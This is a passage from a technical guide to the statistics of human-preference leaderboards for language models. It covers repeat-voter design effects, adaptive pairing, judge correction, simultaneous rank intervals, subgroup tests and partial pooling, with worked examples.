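Recruited panels often have a high m. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) describes MultiPref, in which 189 people labelled about 225 examples each, and HelpSteer2, in which roughly 1,000 people labelled about 75 each. If ρ were 0.05, the design effect would be 4.7 for HelpSteer2 and 12.2 for MultiPref, so MultiPref's roughly 42,500 labels would be equivalent to about 3,500 independent labels. The true ρ could be lower, especially if each person's votes cover many different pairs of models.

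The effective sample size can't exceed the number of people divided by ρ, however many votes each person casts. An age band with 20 people can't provide more than 400 effective votes at ρ = 0.05, so a demographic study gains more from recruiting new people than from asking the same people more questions.

Chatbot Arena averaged 2.7 votes per user in January 2024, which would give a design effect of about 1.09 if everyone voted equally often. Heavy voters raise the design effect, and a small category's ranking may depend on a few of them.

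Lee checked for correlated votes by grouping them by prompt, not by person. Allowing for correlation within these groups left the standard errors almost unchanged, but over 99.9% of the groups contained a single vote, so there was almost no within-group correlation to measure. Lee also considered the case where all votes form one cluster, as they would if one person cast them all. Even a correlation of 0.001 would then make it impossible to detect a margin of 0.05 with 90% power, because the effective sample size couldn't exceed 1,000.

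*Two Emojis of Difference* (2026) shows how much repeat judging can matter, although its data are ratings rather than votes. Three people rated the outputs of eight systems on 290 items. The differences between systems were highly significant when tested against the residual noise in the ratings, but not when tested against the raters' disagreement about which systems were better (p = 0.76). The second test is the relevant one for generalising to other raters.

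Votes by different people on the same prompt are correlated too. In *Which Prompts Make The Difference?* (2023), annotators agreed about 70% of the time. For two evenly matched models, that corresponds to a correlation of 0.4, so ten votes on one prompt would provide about as much information as two votes on separate prompts.

### Getting more from a fixed budget

The most direct remedy for a small subgroup is to oversample it. A subgroup that casts 5.5% of the votes reaches 1,051 votes on a pair only after the whole study has collected about 19,100 on that pair, but a panel can recruit subgroup members directly. The analyst then weights each subgroup by its population share when computing the overall ranking. Oversampling makes the overall result less precise. With 2,000 votes and a subgroup that makes up a tenth of the population, splitting the votes equally between the subgroup and everyone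 else reduces the subgroup's standard error by 55% and increases the overall one by 28%.

Adaptive pairing uses the votes so far to choose which models to compare next. LMSYS designed a rule that favours pairs whose confidence intervals would shrink most with one more vote. In a simulation based on Arena scores, random pairing needed 54% more votes than this rule to estimate the win rates of all pairs to a given precision, but only 5% more to estimate the Bradley–Terry scores. The scores combine direct and indirect evidence, so their precision depends less on which pairs are compared.

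A pairing rule aimed at a specific question can gain more. Sargent and colleagues simulated 10,000 votes on ten models, using an automatic scoring model in place of people. With uniform pairing, they could certify the best model in 38% of trials. Concentrating votes on models that might still be the best raised this to 52%.

Adaptive pairing also requires correcting for uneven sampling with inverse weights, as Arena does. When the simulated site mostly compared the current top five models, nominal 90% intervals for score differences covered the true difference as little as 40% of the time without the weights, against 88% with them. Subgroup rankings face a further problem, because a pairing rule that follows the overall ranking collects few votes on a model that is mediocre overall but strong in one category.

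More discriminating prompts increase the margin itself. LMSYS compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, using another language model as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of comparisons on Python game programming and 53.3% on film recommendations. If these rates were exact, about a dozen votes would resolve the ranking on the first topic and about 2,400 on the second, but 30 prompts are far too few to estimate a margin of 0.033 reliably. Choosing more discriminating prompts also limits the ranking to those prompts. A lead on hard programming tasks does not help someone who wants a film recommendation, and selecting the hardest prompts within a category changes what that category's ranking measures.

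### Language-model judges corrected with human votes

A language model can judge thousands of comparisons cheaply, but its preferences differ from people's. In *Prediction-Powered Ranking of Large Language Models*, Chatzi, Straitouri and colleagues (2024) ranked 12 models using Arena comparisons. When they used only GPT-4's judgements, 7 of the 12 models, including the top two, had a different most likely rank than they had based on human votes. Adding 990 human votes to correct GPT-4's judgements reduced that number to 3.

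The correction is called prediction-powered inference. In its simplest form,

corrected win rate = judge's win rate on all prompts + average of (human vote − judge's vote) on prompts with both

The second term estimates and removes the judge's bias, so the result is right on average even if the judge is poor. A good judge makes it more precise. If the judge votes on an unlimited number of prompts and the analyst weights its votes to minimise variance, the variance falls by a fraction r², where r is the correlation between the judge's votes and people's. For evenly matched models, 75% agreement means r = 0.5, which reduces the variance by a quarter, as if a third more people had voted. GPT-4 agreed with Arena voters 75.6% of the time in LMSYS's check, but that check used lopsided pairs, where much of the agreement comes from both GPT-4 and the voters favouring the stronger model.

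In the simulation by Sargent and colleagues, adding a corrected judge to targeted pairing raised the share of trials that certified the best model from 52% to 74%, but the average rank set shrank by only 10%.

Much of this benefit is available without a correction. In *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026) sorted comparisons into ten bins by the judge's score and sampled human votes from each bin in proportion to its size. On Arena data, sampling without the bins gave a mean squared error 7% to 16% higher. With the bins, even the best possible linear correction reduced the error by only 1% to 5% across their datasets, and corrections fitted separately in each bin often increased it. With 100 human votes across four task groups, ten bins per group left most bins with two votes, and five worked better.

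These overall results don't guarantee that the correction holds inside a subgroup. Suppose coding and writing prompts are equally common, and a judge is accurate on coding but overstates A's win rate by 0.06 on writing. The overall correction subtracts 0.03 everywhere, which leaves A's win rate 0.03 too low in coding and 0.03 too high in writing. Either error could reverse a true margin of 0.02. Chatzi and colleagues assume a single fixed distribution of prompts and votes. Sargent and colleagues target one global ranking and leave rankings for particular users or tasks to future work.

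Estimating the judge's bias from each subgroup's own human votes solves this problem. *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation* (Fisch, Maynez et al., 2024) does this for separate types of input. It weights the judge differently in each, because a judge may be reliable on factual questions and poor on open-ended ones. The paper combines the results into an overall estimate, but the same calculation within one type gives a valid estimate for that type if it has enough human votes. At r = 0.5, a subgroup that needed 1,051 human votes to detect a margin of 0.05 would still need about 790 with the judge.

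The judge helps less with demographic groups because, unless its instructions describe the voter, it gives the same verdict on a pair of answers whether the voter is 20 or 70. Its votes can reduce the noise from groups seeing different prompts, but only the groups' own votes show where their preferences differ.

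## Confidence intervals for an ordering

Ranking one model above another is a claim about the difference between their scores. Leaderboards usually print an interval for each score instead, so readers have to compare the intervals by eye. They can then miss a real difference between two models or, on a long leaderboard, see differences that do not exist.

### Intervals for differences

The order of two models can be resolved even when the confidence intervals for their ratings overlap. On a 13-model leaderboard that LMArena (2025) dated 3 December 2025, the fifth-placed model had a rating of 1,139 ± 5 and the eighth-placed model 1,130 ± 5, so their intervals (1,134 to 1,144 and 1,125 to 1,135) overlap by a point. If the errors in the two ratings are independent, the half-width of the interval for the difference is √(5² + 5²), or about 7. The difference is therefore 9 ± 7, and the pair is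 resolved because that interval, 2 to 16, excludes zero.

Comparing endpoints is too strict here because it allows for both ratings being off by their full 5 points at once, in opposite directions, which is much less likely than a 5-point error in one of them. Two intervals of half-width h stop overlapping when the gap between the ratings reaches 2h, but the difference is resolved once the gap passes 1.41h. For a single pair, requiring the 95% intervals to separate amounts to testing at the 0.6% level instead of the 5% level.

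Errors in fitted scores are usually correlated, because the scores come from the same votes. The exact formula is

variance of the difference = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance depends on how the analyst fixes the scale. If the analyst fixes one model's score, that model's interval has zero width, and every other model's interval is for the difference between its score and the fixed score. With ten evenly matched and evenly compared models, this makes the other nine intervals about 1.5 times as wide as they would be if the analyst fixed the average score. The intervals for differences between two models' scores are the same either way. Avelar Menendez and colleagues warn that ranks inferred from individual intervals can be correct more or less often than the stated confidence level.

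With only two models, an interval for A's win rate against B already describes the difference between them, and their order is resolved if the interval excludes 0.5.

### From differences to ranks

Building a rank set requires the estimated difference between every pair of models, the standard error of each difference, and a multiplier for the standard errors. For a 95% interval on one pair, the multiplier is 1.96. The largest error among many pairs is usually bigger than the error in a given pair, so the intervals must be wider for all of them to contain the true differences at once with 95% confidence.

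Resampling gives the right multiplier. The analyst resamples the votes, refits the scores, and measures how far each pair's new difference lies from its original difference, in standard errors. Only the largest of these deviations matters. After a thousand or so resamples, the multiplier c is the value that 95% of the largest deviations do not exceed. Each pair's interval is then

difference ± c × standard error

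and the last step is counting:

best possible rank = 1 + number of models resolved above

worst possible rank = number of models − number of models resolved below

This use of the bootstrap avoids the problem with bootstrapped ranks, because the analyst resamples score differences and converts them to ranks only at the end. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* explains why the result is valid. At least 95% of the time, all the intervals contain the true differences at once. Every resolved pair is then in the right order, so every rank set contains the true rank.

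The analyst can avoid refitting the scores for every resample. Avelar Menendez and colleagues estimate how the errors in the scores vary together and simulate from a normal distribution with that covariance. Fan, Lou and colleagues (2022), in *Ranking Inferences Based on the Top Choice of Multiway Comparisons*, keep the original votes and multiply their contributions to the scores by random numbers. They prove that in large samples their rank intervals are narrower than earlier ones based on a Bonferroni-type bound. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% error rate equally among the comparisons and ignores that comparisons sharing a model have related errors. For ten evenly compared models, it gives a multiplier of 3.26, against 3.16 for the largest-deviation method, which makes the intervals about 3% wider.

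The theory behind the 2022 method requires repeated votes on each pair that voters compare. A small category may have one vote on some pairs and none on others. *Spectral Ranking Inferences based on General Multiway Comparisons* (Fan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) extends rank intervals to such uneven designs, including pairs with a single vote.

### Four models by hand

Suppose 3,600 decisive votes, spread evenly over the six pairs of four nearly equal models, give ratings of 1,048 for W, 1,024 for X, 1,010 for Y and 980 for Z. The difference between any two ratings has a standard error of about 10 points, by the formula for evenly compared models. The multiplier for six pairs in this design is 2.57, so each interval extends about 26 points on either side of the estimated difference.

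| Pair | Difference | Interval | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| W and X | 24 | −2 to 50 | No |
| W and Y | 38 | 12 to 64 | Yes |
| W and Z | 68 | 42 to 94 | Yes |
| X and Y | 14 | −12 to 40 | No |
| X and Z | 44 | 18 to 70 | Yes |
| Y and Z | 30 | 4 to 56 | Yes |

Counting the resolved pairs gives the rank sets.

| Model | Resolved above it | Resolved below it | Rank set |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | none | Y, Z | 1 to 2 |
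| X | none | Z | 1 to 3 |
| Y | W | Z | 2 to 3 |
| Z | W, X, Y | none | 4 |

The rank sets of W and Y both include rank 2, yet the data resolve W above Y. The order of two models can therefore be resolved even when their rank sets overlap. The table also shows why unresolved models can't always be sorted into tied groups. X is unresolved against both W and Y, but W and Y are resolved against each other.

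The same sets show which models could be at the top of the ranking. At this confidence level, W is in the top two and Z is not, while X and Y could be in or out. W and X both remain candidates for best model, because no model is resolved above either of them. *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* (2026) builds candidate sets in this way. It notes that two-sided intervals over all pairs are a cautious choice for this purpose, and that one-sided stepwise procedures can rule out more candidates.

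### One model or all models

The rank sets above are simultaneous, meaning all four are correct together at least 95% of the time. A marginal rank set is correct 95% of the time for one model the analyst named before seeing the results. It needs intervals only for the differences involving that model, so the multiplier is smaller.

Suppose W's developer decided, before seeing the results, to estimate W's rank. Only the three differences involving W now matter, instead of all six, so the multiplier falls from 2.57 to 2.35. Gaps above 23.5 points are resolved, including the 24-point gap between W and X, so W's marginal rank set contains only rank 1. A reader who asks whether W is really the best only because it came first on the leaderboard needs the simultaneous set, which still allows rank 2, because luck may have put W first.

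*Rank Intervals for Leaderboards* (2026) and *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (Neuhof and Benjamini, 2026) both warn that marginal sets do not support picking a model after seeing the ranking. Simultaneous sets remain valid however the reader picks the model. A leaderboard of twenty models with marginal 95% sets could have one wrong set on average, and readers could not tell which one from the leaderboard.

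Neuhof and Benjamini build both marginal and simultaneous sets from p-values. They test every pair of models in both directions and apply Holm's correction, which compares the smallest of k p-values with α/k, the next smallest with α/(k − 1), and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. They correct separately for each model to get marginal sets, and across all M(M − 1) tests to get simultaneous sets. Holm's correction is valid however the tests are correlated, but resampling can give narrower sets when there are many votes.

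### Arena's rank spread

In November 2025, LMArena changed how it reports ranks. Each model now has a raw rank, its place in the order of scores, with no ties. Beside it is a rank spread, for which Arena gives this formula:

best rank = 1 + number of models whose lower endpoint is above this model's upper endpoint

worst rank = 1 + number of other models whose upper endpoint is above this model's lower endpoint

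The formula computes a model's best rank from the upper endpoint of its individual score interval and the lower endpoints of the other models' intervals. It computes the worst rank from the model's lower endpoint and the other models' upper endpoints.

On the December 2025 leaderboard, the fourth-placed model's confidence interval ran from 1,137 to 1,147. Three models had lower endpoints above 1,147, so its best rank was 4. Six other models, including those three, had upper endpoints above 1,137, so its worst rank was 7. The eighth-placed model's interval ran from 1,125 to 1,135, and its ranks ranged from 5 to 11.

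Arena calls two models tied if their spreads overlap. By that rule the fourth- and eighth-placed models are tied, although their score intervals do not touch. A comparison of two particular models is therefore best based on the difference between their scores rather than on their spreads.

Arena's formula differs from the difference-based method in two ways that partly cancel out. Comparing endpoints is strict for a single pair, but Arena's description mentions no adjustment for the number of models, and LMArena's ranking software produces ordinary 95% intervals for the scores. For two models with ratings of ± 5 on a 13-model leaderboard, the three approaches require different gaps:

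| Method | Smallest resolved gap |
|---|---|
| Difference, one pair chosen in advance | 7 points |
| Arena's comparison of endpoints | 10 points |
| Differences, all 78 pairs together | about 12 points |

The last figure assumes that all 13 ratings are about equally precise and have independent errors. The 9-point gap between the fifth- and eighth-placed models is therefore large enough to distinguish them if the pair was chosen beforehand, but not if it was picked out after seeing the ranking.

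Arena's rule becomes less reliable as the list grows. Suppose all the models are equally good and their ratings have independent errors with equal standard errors. With five models, at least one pair of ordinary 95% intervals fails to overlap in under 5% of studies. This rises to about 15% with ten models and 81% with fifty. A rank spread on a long leaderboard can therefore exclude ranks it should contain, so a difference-based simultaneous set would be safer.

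The original Chatbot Arena method, which LMSYS described in 2024, included a correction that used one confidence region for all scores at once. LMSYS called this correction "technically required" because a model's rank depends on every score. It was also very conservative. For 50 models, a region of this type extends about 8 standard errors to either side of each score, whereas separate intervals need to extend only about 3.3 to cover all the scores together. LMSYS plotted the intervals with and without the correction.

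### Gaps too small to matter

With enough votes, a study can detect a difference that nobody would notice. About 660,000 direct votes give a 90% chance of distinguishing a win rate of 0.502 from 0.5. An indifference zone prevents such a small gap from affecting the ranks. The analyst chooses the smallest gap that matters, g, and ranks one model above another only if the confidence interval for their difference lies entirely above g.

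In the four-model example, let g be 14 rating points, or about two percentage points of win rate. A pair now needs an observed gap of about 40 points to be clearly ordered, which is the 14-point zone plus the 26-point half-width. The only clear orderings left are W above Z and X above Z. W's rank set widens to 1 to 3, Y's to 1 to 4, and Z's to 3 to 4.

Neuhof and Benjamini applied the idea to MMLU, a benchmark of multiple-choice questions. With no indifference zone, some analyses gave each of 15 models a single rank. When they required a difference of more than two percentage points in accuracy, the rank intervals overlapped. They say the analyst can set this threshold, g, in advance from knowledge of the application or choose it from the scores. The second option requires separate data or reserving part of the permitted error rate for the choice.

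### What to resample

A confidence interval describes how much a result would change if the study were repeated, so the analyst has to decide which parts of the study would be new in the repeat. Resampling individual votes treats each vote as an independent draw. Resampling people, with all of each person's votes kept together, estimates how much the result would vary with new voters. Resampling prompts in the same way estimates how much it would vary with new prompts.

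Neuhof and Benjamini show how much the choice of unit can matter. Their MMLU data cover 57 subjects, with 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. Treating all 570,000 answers from a model as independent separated the models clearly, but supports conclusions only about these questions and wordings. When they used the 57 subjects as units, the intervals widened and three models could have ranked fourth. With the prompt wordings as units, the models separated clearly again, even when they kept only 57 wordings. The average differences between models were the same in all three analyses, but the intervals changed because those differences varied much more between subjects than between wordings.

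In a preference study, people are often the most important unit. Suppose 20 people cast the 100 votes in category 1 of the A and B example, five votes each, and two votes by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The design effect is 1.8, so the interval for A's 61% win rate is 1.34 times as wide as it would be for independent votes. It runs from 0.48 to 0.74 instead of 0.51 to 0.71, and so includes an even split. This interval is probably still a little too narrow, because 20 people are too few to estimate precisely how much people differ.

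*Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making* resamples participants in this way. According to the paper, the result holds only if the participants resemble independent draws from the population of interest, and it does not automatically extend to all users of a platform.

Resampling people also resamples the prompts in an arena where almost every prompt has one vote, but not in a panel where many people judge the same prompts. If all 500 members of a panel compare two models on the same 20 coding questions, resampling the members gives a narrow interval that applies only to those 20 questions. To draw a conclusion about coding in general, the analyst has to resample the questions as well.

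### Looking at ten categories at once

In category 1, A won 61 of 100 votes. Assuming independent votes, the ordinary 95% interval for A's win rate is 0.61 ± 1.96 × 0.049, or about 0.51 to 0.71. Category 1 is the only one of the ten categories whose interval excludes 0.5.

But with ten 95% intervals, at least one category would appear to favour a model about 40% of the time (1 − 0.95^10) even if voters in every category were evenly split. The Bonferroni correction limits this chance to 5% by allowing each category an error rate of 0.5%. The multiplier rises from 1.96 to 2.81, and the interval for category 1 becomes 0.47 to 0.75. That interval includes 0.5, so we cannot tell in any category whether voters prefer A or B.

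Whether a reader needs the adjusted interval depends on how they chose the category. A reader who planned from the start to use a model for prompts like those in category 1, and looks only at that result, can use the ordinary interval, but one who scans all ten categories and picks the most striking result needs the adjusted one. Readers of a study that publishes all ten results may do either, so the study should print both intervals or at least state which kind it uses.

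Adjustment also raises the number of votes a study needs. Detecting a true win rate of 0.53 with 90% power takes 2,919 votes per category without adjustment and about 4,600 with the correction for ten categories.

Comparing ten models in ten categories involves 450 pairwise differences, which need a Bonferroni multiplier of about 3.9. Adjusting only within each category limits the chance of any error among that category's rank sets, but the chance of at least one error across all ten categories could again reach 40% or more.

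Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *Low Rank for Rank*, apply the largest-deviation method to the score differences between models in all categories at once, which allows for correlation between them. Their Arena study has 4,350 such differences, from thirty models in ten categories. They also pool information across categories to estimate the scores, which relies on the categories having related preferences.

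### Intervals for small counts

The interval p ± 1.96 standard errors works well for 100 votes near an even split, but not for ten votes. If A wins 8 of 10 votes, the interval runs from 0.55 to 1.05. The upper end is impossible, and the lower end is above 0.5, which wrongly implies that the votes are enough to rank the pair. Two evenly matched models would produce a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2, in either direction, about 11% of the time.

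The Wilson interval corrects this by asking which true win rates would make the observed result unsurprising. For each possible rate, it uses the standard error at that rate, not at the observed one. With observed rate p, n votes and multiplier z, the endpoints are

(p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) / (1 + z²/n)

For 8 wins out of 10, this gives 0.49 to 0.94, which includes an even split. A Bayesian interval that starts by treating all win rates as equally plausible gives almost the same result, 0.48 to 0.94.

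| Result | p ± 1.96 standard errors | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 0.55 to 1.05 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 to 1.00 | 0.72 to 1.00 |
| 61 of 100 | 0.51 to 0.71 | 0.51 to 0.70 |

When A wins all ten votes, the bootstrap gives an interval of zero width, as the simple formula does, because every resample also contains ten wins. If a model wins every vote in a subgroup, no finite Bradley–Terry score fits best, since a higher score always makes the votes more probable. This can also happen when the original votes include a loss but a resample leaves it out. A Bayesian prior that treats extreme scores as unlikely keeps the estimates finite.

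Wilson and Bayesian intervals are better defaults for subgroup win rates because small cells are common. A model with 55 expert votes spread over a dozen opponents averages fewer than five per opponent. The adjustments described above work with both intervals. For ten categories, the analyst uses z = 2.81 in the Wilson formula, and for repeat voters, the analyst replaces n with the effective sample size.

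### Unresolved does not mean equal

In category 7, A won 52 of 100 votes, and the 95% interval for its win rate runs from 0.42 to 0.62. Since the interval includes 0.5, the votes do not show which model is better. They do not show that the models are equally good either, because the interval is consistent with anything from a 55-point Elo lead for B to an 84-point Elo lead for A. Avelar Menendez and colleagues call such pairs "unresolved", which avoids suggesting a tie.

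Finding few significant differences between models doesn't show that they are equivalent. Neuhof and Benjamini describe the models as "almost equivalent" on MMLU's virology questions because few of the differences between them were significant. But with only 100 questions, the comparison could have missed differences of several percentage points.

A claim of equivalence requires a range of differences that the analyst regards as negligible, chosen before seeing the data, and an interval narrow enough to fit inside it. Suppose someone choosing between A and B would ignore any margin up to 0.05. The models are equivalent for that person if the whole interval for the win rate lies between 0.45 and 0.55. An interval can then support several conclusions:

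| Interval for A's win rate | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| 0.56 to 0.64 | A is better by more than 0.05 |
| 0.51 to 0.54 | A is better, but by a negligible amount |
| 0.46 to 0.54 | Any difference is negligible, and its direction is unknown |
| 0.42 to 0.62 | Neither a difference nor equivalence is established |

The usual test of equivalence at the 5% level uses a 90% interval, because it consists of two one-sided tests, one for each end of the equivalence range. If the models are truly equal, a study needs about 2.71/g² votes for a 90% chance of establishing equivalence to within g. That is 1,082 votes for g = 0.05 and about 6,800 for g = 0.02, nearly the same as for detecting a margin of that size. If the models differ slightly, the study needs more votes, because the interval will be centred nearer to one end of the range.

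Even all 1,000 votes in the A and B example are not quite enough to determine the order at the 95% level. They also do not establish equivalence to within 0.05, because the 90% interval, 0.504 to 0.556, extends past 0.55. In the separate categories, a 90% interval from 100 votes is about 0.16 wide, so it cannot fit inside the 0.10-wide equivalence range whatever the result.

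## Testing whether subgroups differ and pooling their data

A confidence interval for one subgroup shows whether its votes are enough to rank one model above another, but finding out whether two subgroups differ requires a test of the difference between them. When the subgroups may well share the same preferences, combining their votes usually gives a better estimate for each.

### Resolved in one subgroup, unresolved in another

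In the A and B example, A won 61 of 100 votes in category 1 and 52 in category 7. The ordinary 95% interval for A's win rate excludes 0.5 in category 1 but not in category 7, so a reader might conclude that voters prefer A for the first type of prompt and have no preference for the second.

Medical researchers have long made the same mistake with subgroups of patients. Suppose a treatment works equally well in men and women, and a trial with equal numbers of each has 80% power overall. Power within each sex is about 50%, so there is a 50% chance that exactly one of the two results is significant, as *p value variability and subgroup testing* points out. With votes, if A's true win rate is 0.53 in all ten categories, there is about a 60% chance that at least one category is resolved, and most of the others will almost always be unresolved.

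Even a large gap between p-values can be due to chance. Gelman (2016), in *Marginally Significant Effects as Evidence for Hypotheses*, compares p-values of 0.005 and 0.2 from two equally precise experiments. They correspond to estimates 2.8 and 1.3 standard errors from zero. The difference between the estimates is 1.5, with a standard error of 1.4.

The direct test divides the difference between two win rates by its standard error:

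z = (p₁ − p₂) / √(SE₁² + SE₂²)

The difference between categories 1 and 7 is 0.09 with a standard error of 0.07, so z is 1.3 and the p-value is 0.20. The 95% interval runs from −0.05 to 0.23.

*Interaction revisited* (Altman and Bland, 2003) applies this test to trials of hormone replacement therapy. The therapy reduced fractures by 33% in women under 60 (p = 0.03) and by 12% in older women (p = 0.22), but the p-value for the difference between the age groups was 0.2. Many trial reports omit the test. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting randomised trials, cites a survey in which only 42% of 35 reports with subgroup analyses used it. *High prevalence of potential biases threatens the interpretation of trials* found the test in 10 of 43 such reports.

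The formula requires independent estimates, so Altman and Bland warn against using it to compare a subset with the whole group. Category 10 should be compared with the other nine categories, where A won 484 of 900 votes. The difference is 0.078 with a standard error of 0.053, which gives a p-value of 0.14.

On a leaderboard with more than two models, the test applies to the gap between two models' scores in each subgroup. A single model's scores in two subgroups aren't directly comparable, because each fit sets its own zero point. Analysts also have to choose between win rates and ratings, and *Assessing subgroup effects with binary data* advises fixing the scale before the analysis because the result can depend on it. A rise in win rate from 0.50 to 0.55 equals 35 rating points, while a rise from 0.90 to 0.95 equals 130. The two scales nearly agree for small margins. Ties can matter more,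 because if analysts count them as half-wins, two categories with the same decisive votes but different tie rates will have different win rates.

### One test for all the subgroups

Ten categories make 45 pairs, so the pair with the largest gap will often look significant. Categories 1 and 10 differ by 0.15 (p = 0.03), but chance alone typically produces a gap that large between the best and worst of ten identical categories, as in the winner's curse example.

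A joint test avoids picking a pair. Cochran's Q adds up each category's squared distance from the overall win rate, measured in standard errors:

Q = Σ (pᵢ − p)² / SE²

If all k categories share one win rate, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom and a mean of k − 1. In the example, the squared deviations from 53 votes add up to 196, and the variance of each count is 100 × 0.53 × 0.47, or 24.9. Q is therefore 7.9 on 9 degrees of freedom, with a p-value of about 0.55. The ten results vary slightly less than they would on average if every category had the same true win rate.

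The joint test covers differences of any kind, so it has less power to detect a specific one. Researchers who planned in advance to compare technical categories with the rest can split Q into a part between the two sets and a part within them. *Introduction to Trial‐Level Subgroup Analysis* (Godolphin, Tweed and Fisher, 2026) does this for ten hypothetical trials of a blood-pressure drug. The total Q is 18.2, of which 13.6 lies between the low-dose and high-dose trials, giving a p-value of 0.0002 on one degree of freedom.

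Testing whether two groups of categories differ requires choosing the groups without using the results. In the A and B table, A won 56.6% of votes in categories 1 to 5 and 49.4% in categories 6 to 10 (p = 0.02). But the table lists the categories in order of A's win rate. Even if A's true win rate were the same in all ten categories, sorting them this way would produce an average gap of 7.4 percentage points between the top and bottom halves, slightly more than the 7.2 points in the table.

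For M models, the joint test compares one set of Bradley–Terry scores for everyone against a separate set for each of k subgroups. Twice the improvement in log-likelihood follows roughly a chi-square distribution with (k − 1)(M − 1) degrees of freedom. The approximation needs many votes on each model, which small subgroups often lack.

### Shuffling the labels

A permutation test needs no such approximation. If subgroup labels have nothing to do with preferences, reassigning them at random should produce rank shifts about as large as the observed ones. For demographic groups, the procedure is:

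1. Fit a ranking in each group and measure the disagreement, for example by the average rank shift between the group and everyone else.
2. Shuffle the group labels among the voters, keeping each voter's votes together and each group the same size.
3. Refit the rankings and measure the disagreement again.
4. Repeat a thousand or more times.

The p-value is (1 + b)/(1 + B), where B is the number of shuffles and b is the number of shuffles in which the disagreement is at least as large as in the real data. In the A and B example, with disagreement measured by the number of reversals, about 40% of shuffles would produce three or more.

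Any measure of how subgroups differ gives a valid test if the analyst chooses it beforehand, but some measures are more sensitive than others. Differences in scores are usually more sensitive than rank shifts, because a swap between two models with nearly equal scores changes the ranks as much as a swap between two with very different scores.

Rastogi, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2020), in *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions*, developed a test for differences between two groups' preferences that needs no ranking model. For each pair of items, they estimate the squared difference between the groups' win rates, corrected so that it averages zero when the groups agree. They shuffle the group labels within each pair, which keeps the number of comparisons per pair fixed in each group. When each person ranks many items, they shuffle the labels between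 people instead, keeping each person's choices together because those choices are related. Using data from a survey of 5,000 people, they found that preferences among ten types of sushi differed by age, gender and region.

They also prove that without assumptions about how win rates relate across pairs, no test can reliably detect a difference between groups when each group has only one comparison per pair. Many small categories have no more than that. Bradley–Terry scores avoid this limit by combining votes from different pairs, but this assumes that one score per model is enough to describe the win rates within each group.

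Shuffling all voters tests whether two professions vote differently for any reason, including that one asks harder questions. Shuffling only among votes on the same type of prompt removes much of the effect of question difficulty. *PerfArena* (Rua, Mersha and colleagues, 2026) shuffles programming-language labels within each coding problem for a similar reason, although it ranks models by the speed and resource use of their code rather than by votes.

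Noisy rankings can look like evidence of different tastes. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) fitted separate rankings for 115 Chatbot Arena users with at least 25 votes each. The average correlation between a user's Bradley–Terry ranking and the overall one was 0.04, which they take as strong evidence that individual preferences diverge. But these users submitted only 59 different prompts on average. If that many votes were spread evenly over 20 near-equal models, the difference between two ratings would have a standard error of about 200 points. The average correlation was 0.43 when Elo ratings were calculated from the same votes, so the low figure depends heavily on the rating method. Gârbacea and colleagues tested the average against zero, but a better benchmark would be the correlation after randomly exchanging votes between users.

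*Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (Moondra, Lanka and colleagues, 2026) compares language groups with random groups of Arena votes and finds a much wider spread of scores within languages. It includes groups with as few as 50 votes. Scores in small groups spread widely by chance, so the comparison is fair only if the random groups are as small as the language groups.

### Categories that share votes

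When the same vote counts in several category rankings, the categories' results are not independent, and the formulas for z and Q no longer apply. Suppose coding and mathematics have 500 votes each and share 200 of them. The shared votes contribute equally to both win rates, so the difference between the rates depends only on the 300 votes unique to each category. The standard error of that difference is 0.024, but the formula for independent groups gives 0.032, which makes the test too conservative.

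A permutation test can handle the overlap by keeping each prompt's labels together when it shuffles them. If a prompt is labelled "coding, mathematics, hard", the shuffle gives all three labels to another prompt, so every shuffled dataset has the same overlaps as the real one.

This still doesn't show which label matters. If B does better on coding prompts, that may be because many of them are hard. Splitting the votes by every combination of labels would separate the effect of coding from that of difficulty, but ten yes/no labels give 1,024 combinations, most with very few votes. A more practical approach is to fit a single statistical model with an adjustment for each label, as *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026) does for people who belong to several demographic groups at once.

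### When the test finds no difference

The p-value of 0.55 in the A and B example does not show that voters have the same preferences in all ten categories. Let τ be the standard deviation of A's true win rate across categories. If the average is 0.53 and τ is 0.03, voters prefer B in about one category in six. With 100 votes per category, Q would detect this variation at the 5% level only 19% of the time. Reaching 90% power would take about 850 votes per category.

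Medical statisticians sometimes use a 10% level for these tests because the tests have low power. Godolphin and colleagues say researchers should agree on that level in advance. Here, it raises the power only to 29%. It also allows more false alarms, and *The hazards of chasing subgroups in neutral stroke trials* recommends reporting how many to expect. Ten separate tests at the 10% level produce one false alarm on average if no real differences exist.

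Rastogi and colleagues tested whether the relative strength of football teams in four European leagues changed between two seasons and obtained a p-value of 0.971. This null result rests on little information because each pair of teams plays only twice a season and the test leaves out draws. A pair contributes to the statistic only if both matches had a winner in both seasons.

An estimate of τ is more informative than the p-value. The variance of the observed win rates minus the variance expected from sampling gives an estimate of τ². In the example, the observed variance is 0.0022 and the expected sampling variance is 0.0025, so the difference is negative and the estimate of τ is zero. However, the 95% interval for τ runs from 0 to about 0.07. If τ were 0.07, true win rates could easily range from 0.40 to 0.65.

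### Partial pooling

There are two simple estimates for a category. One uses only the category's own votes and is noisy, while the other uses the overall win rate and ignores any real difference. Partial pooling takes a weighted average:

pooled estimate = w × category's win rate + (1 − w) × overall win rate

w = τ² / (τ² + 1/(4n))

The term 1/(4n) is the sampling variance of a win rate near 0.5 based on n votes. The weight on the category's own result therefore rises with the number of votes and with the real variation between categories.

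| Spread of true win rates τ | 100 votes | 400 votes | 2,500 votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.50 |
| 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.59 | 0.90 |
| 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 0.99 |

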